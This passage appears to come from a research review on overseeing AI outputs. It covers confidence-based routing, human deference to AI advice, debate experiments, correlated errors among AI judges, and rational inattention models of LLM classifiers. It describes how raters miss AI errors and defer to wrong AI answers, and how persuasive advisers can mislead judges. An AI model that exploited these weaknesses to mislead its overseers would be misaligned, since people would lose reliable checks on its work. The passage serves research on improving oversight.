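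The routers failed because a model's confidence doesn't reliably show where a person would do better. If we pick one of Sonnet's correct answers and one of its errors at random, its stated confidence is higher for the correct answer 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On unsafe robot instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer in all five attempts on 39 items that the human group got right, so a router based on consistency kept Sonnet's answer on all 39.

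Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similarly small gain from routing, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. They also showed raters an AI's two most likely answers on items where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because raters adopted correct suggestions. On items the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so advice does not always reduce the number of errors people correct.

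Dividing tasks into smaller questions did not help on Xu and colleagues' three deception datasets. They suspect that the smaller questions were about a conversation's topic rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. In terms of the theory, such help makes information easier to get, but not the information raters need to judge deception.

### Randomized experiments on advice

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) avoided the uncertainty about group differences by assigning people at random. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, before and after consulting GPT-3.5. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its direct answers were right for three of each person's four questions.

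The participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting every direct answer from the model. Their stated log odds for the model's answer rose by 1.51 when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. This implies that deference moved them about 1.16 toward the model's answer, right or wrong, and that attention moved them 0.36 toward the correct answer. Participants did learn something, partly by catching the model contradicting itself, but deference had about three times as much effect.

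Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less towards its direct answer and were more accurate when that answer was wrong, though this result came from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was not significantly better.

The second study gave people more time and access to other sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then aimed to spend about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them, chosen at random, also received the model's suggestions for what to check. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought at least one suggestion was likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

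Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accepting all of GPT-4's answers would again have given 75%. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when those answers were wrong. More time may therefore do little to help raters if they already know the assistant's verdict and look mainly for evidence that supports it.

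### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If both are equally persuasive, their persuasive effects cancel out, and any remaining change in the judge's opinion should come from what the judge learned. The judge could still be misled if the wrong answer is easier to argue for.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three short turns for each side. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

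The percentages imply about 92 judges, which is too few for a final accuracy of 57.6% to be clearly above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the improvement after the debate may also be a recovery from an unusually low starting point.

Debate also did better in an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, where judges began with above-chance accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. However, the comparison is tilted against the adviser if it argues for a wrong answer as often as for a right one, as it did in the study by Carro and colleagues. Most real assistants are right more than half the time.

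Debate did not help in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Raters who saw a full argument for each verdict judged 64.9% of the difficult sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for raters without help. They did not rely too much on the AI, but they also did no better when its verdict was right. They had to read at least twice as much text as raters with any other form of help, so many may have ignored the arguments. Help that takes a lot of effort to read can make information harder to get instead of easier.

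### Do AI raters avoid the problem?

AI raters don't get bored, and a developer can give them search tools and more computing time. They still miss errors, and they tend to miss the same ones as other AI models. In the study by Shi and colleagues, correctness had a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, but only 0.41 between a model and the unassisted human groups. Choosing the correct answer whenever either member of a pair gave it would produce 74.9% accuracy for the two models, compared with at least 78.1% for either model paired with people.

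Adding more copies of an AI rater does not solve this. Carro and colleagues formed panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges whose prompts gave them different starting beliefs. When a panel of three had to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time and those in the majority 5%. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. Discussion did raise the accuracy of seven-judge panels that combined different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%.

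Individual AI judges also responded differently to debates. When the prompt included no starting beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Stronger models exist as of late 2026, so current AI raters may do better. But they may also have to judge outputs from newer models, whose errors can be harder to find.

*Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) fitted a rational inattention model to AI judgments. Four language models classified online comments as hate speech or not, while the researchers scrambled the letters in a growing share of the words. GPT-5.2 missed 11% of the hateful comments when the text was clean and 79% when every word was scrambled.

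In their model, scrambling hides some of the hateful content, and the language model then chooses how much of the remaining information to use. With the payoff for a correct answer set to 1, the estimated cost of information ranged from 0.56 for GPT-3.5 to 0.85 for Gemini 2.0. The estimate for GPT-5.2 was 0.63, which implies 83% accuracy on clean text, but GPT-5.2 achieved 88.5%.

The estimates also changed with the sample. When Zhao and Abdi used 1,000 comments instead of 400, with the same kind of scrambling, the cost for GPT-5.2 fell to 0.35 and it replaced GPT-3.5 as the model with the lowest cost. The estimates varied less between kinds of scrambling.

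Zhao and Abdi tested whether the models sensibly used the information they had, Caplin and Dean's condition of "no improving action switches". They could not test whether the models adjusted their attention to the stakes, because the reward never changed. A good fit would therefore not show that language models save effort in the way people do, since a classifier with a fixed error rate and no ability to adjust its effort could produce similar results.

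A better test would vary the reward for a correct answer and let the model choose how much to reason or search before answering. If the model checked more when the reward was higher, and therefore caught more errors, rational inattention would be a useful description of its behavior. Otherwise, the estimated cost is mainly another measure of the model's error rate.
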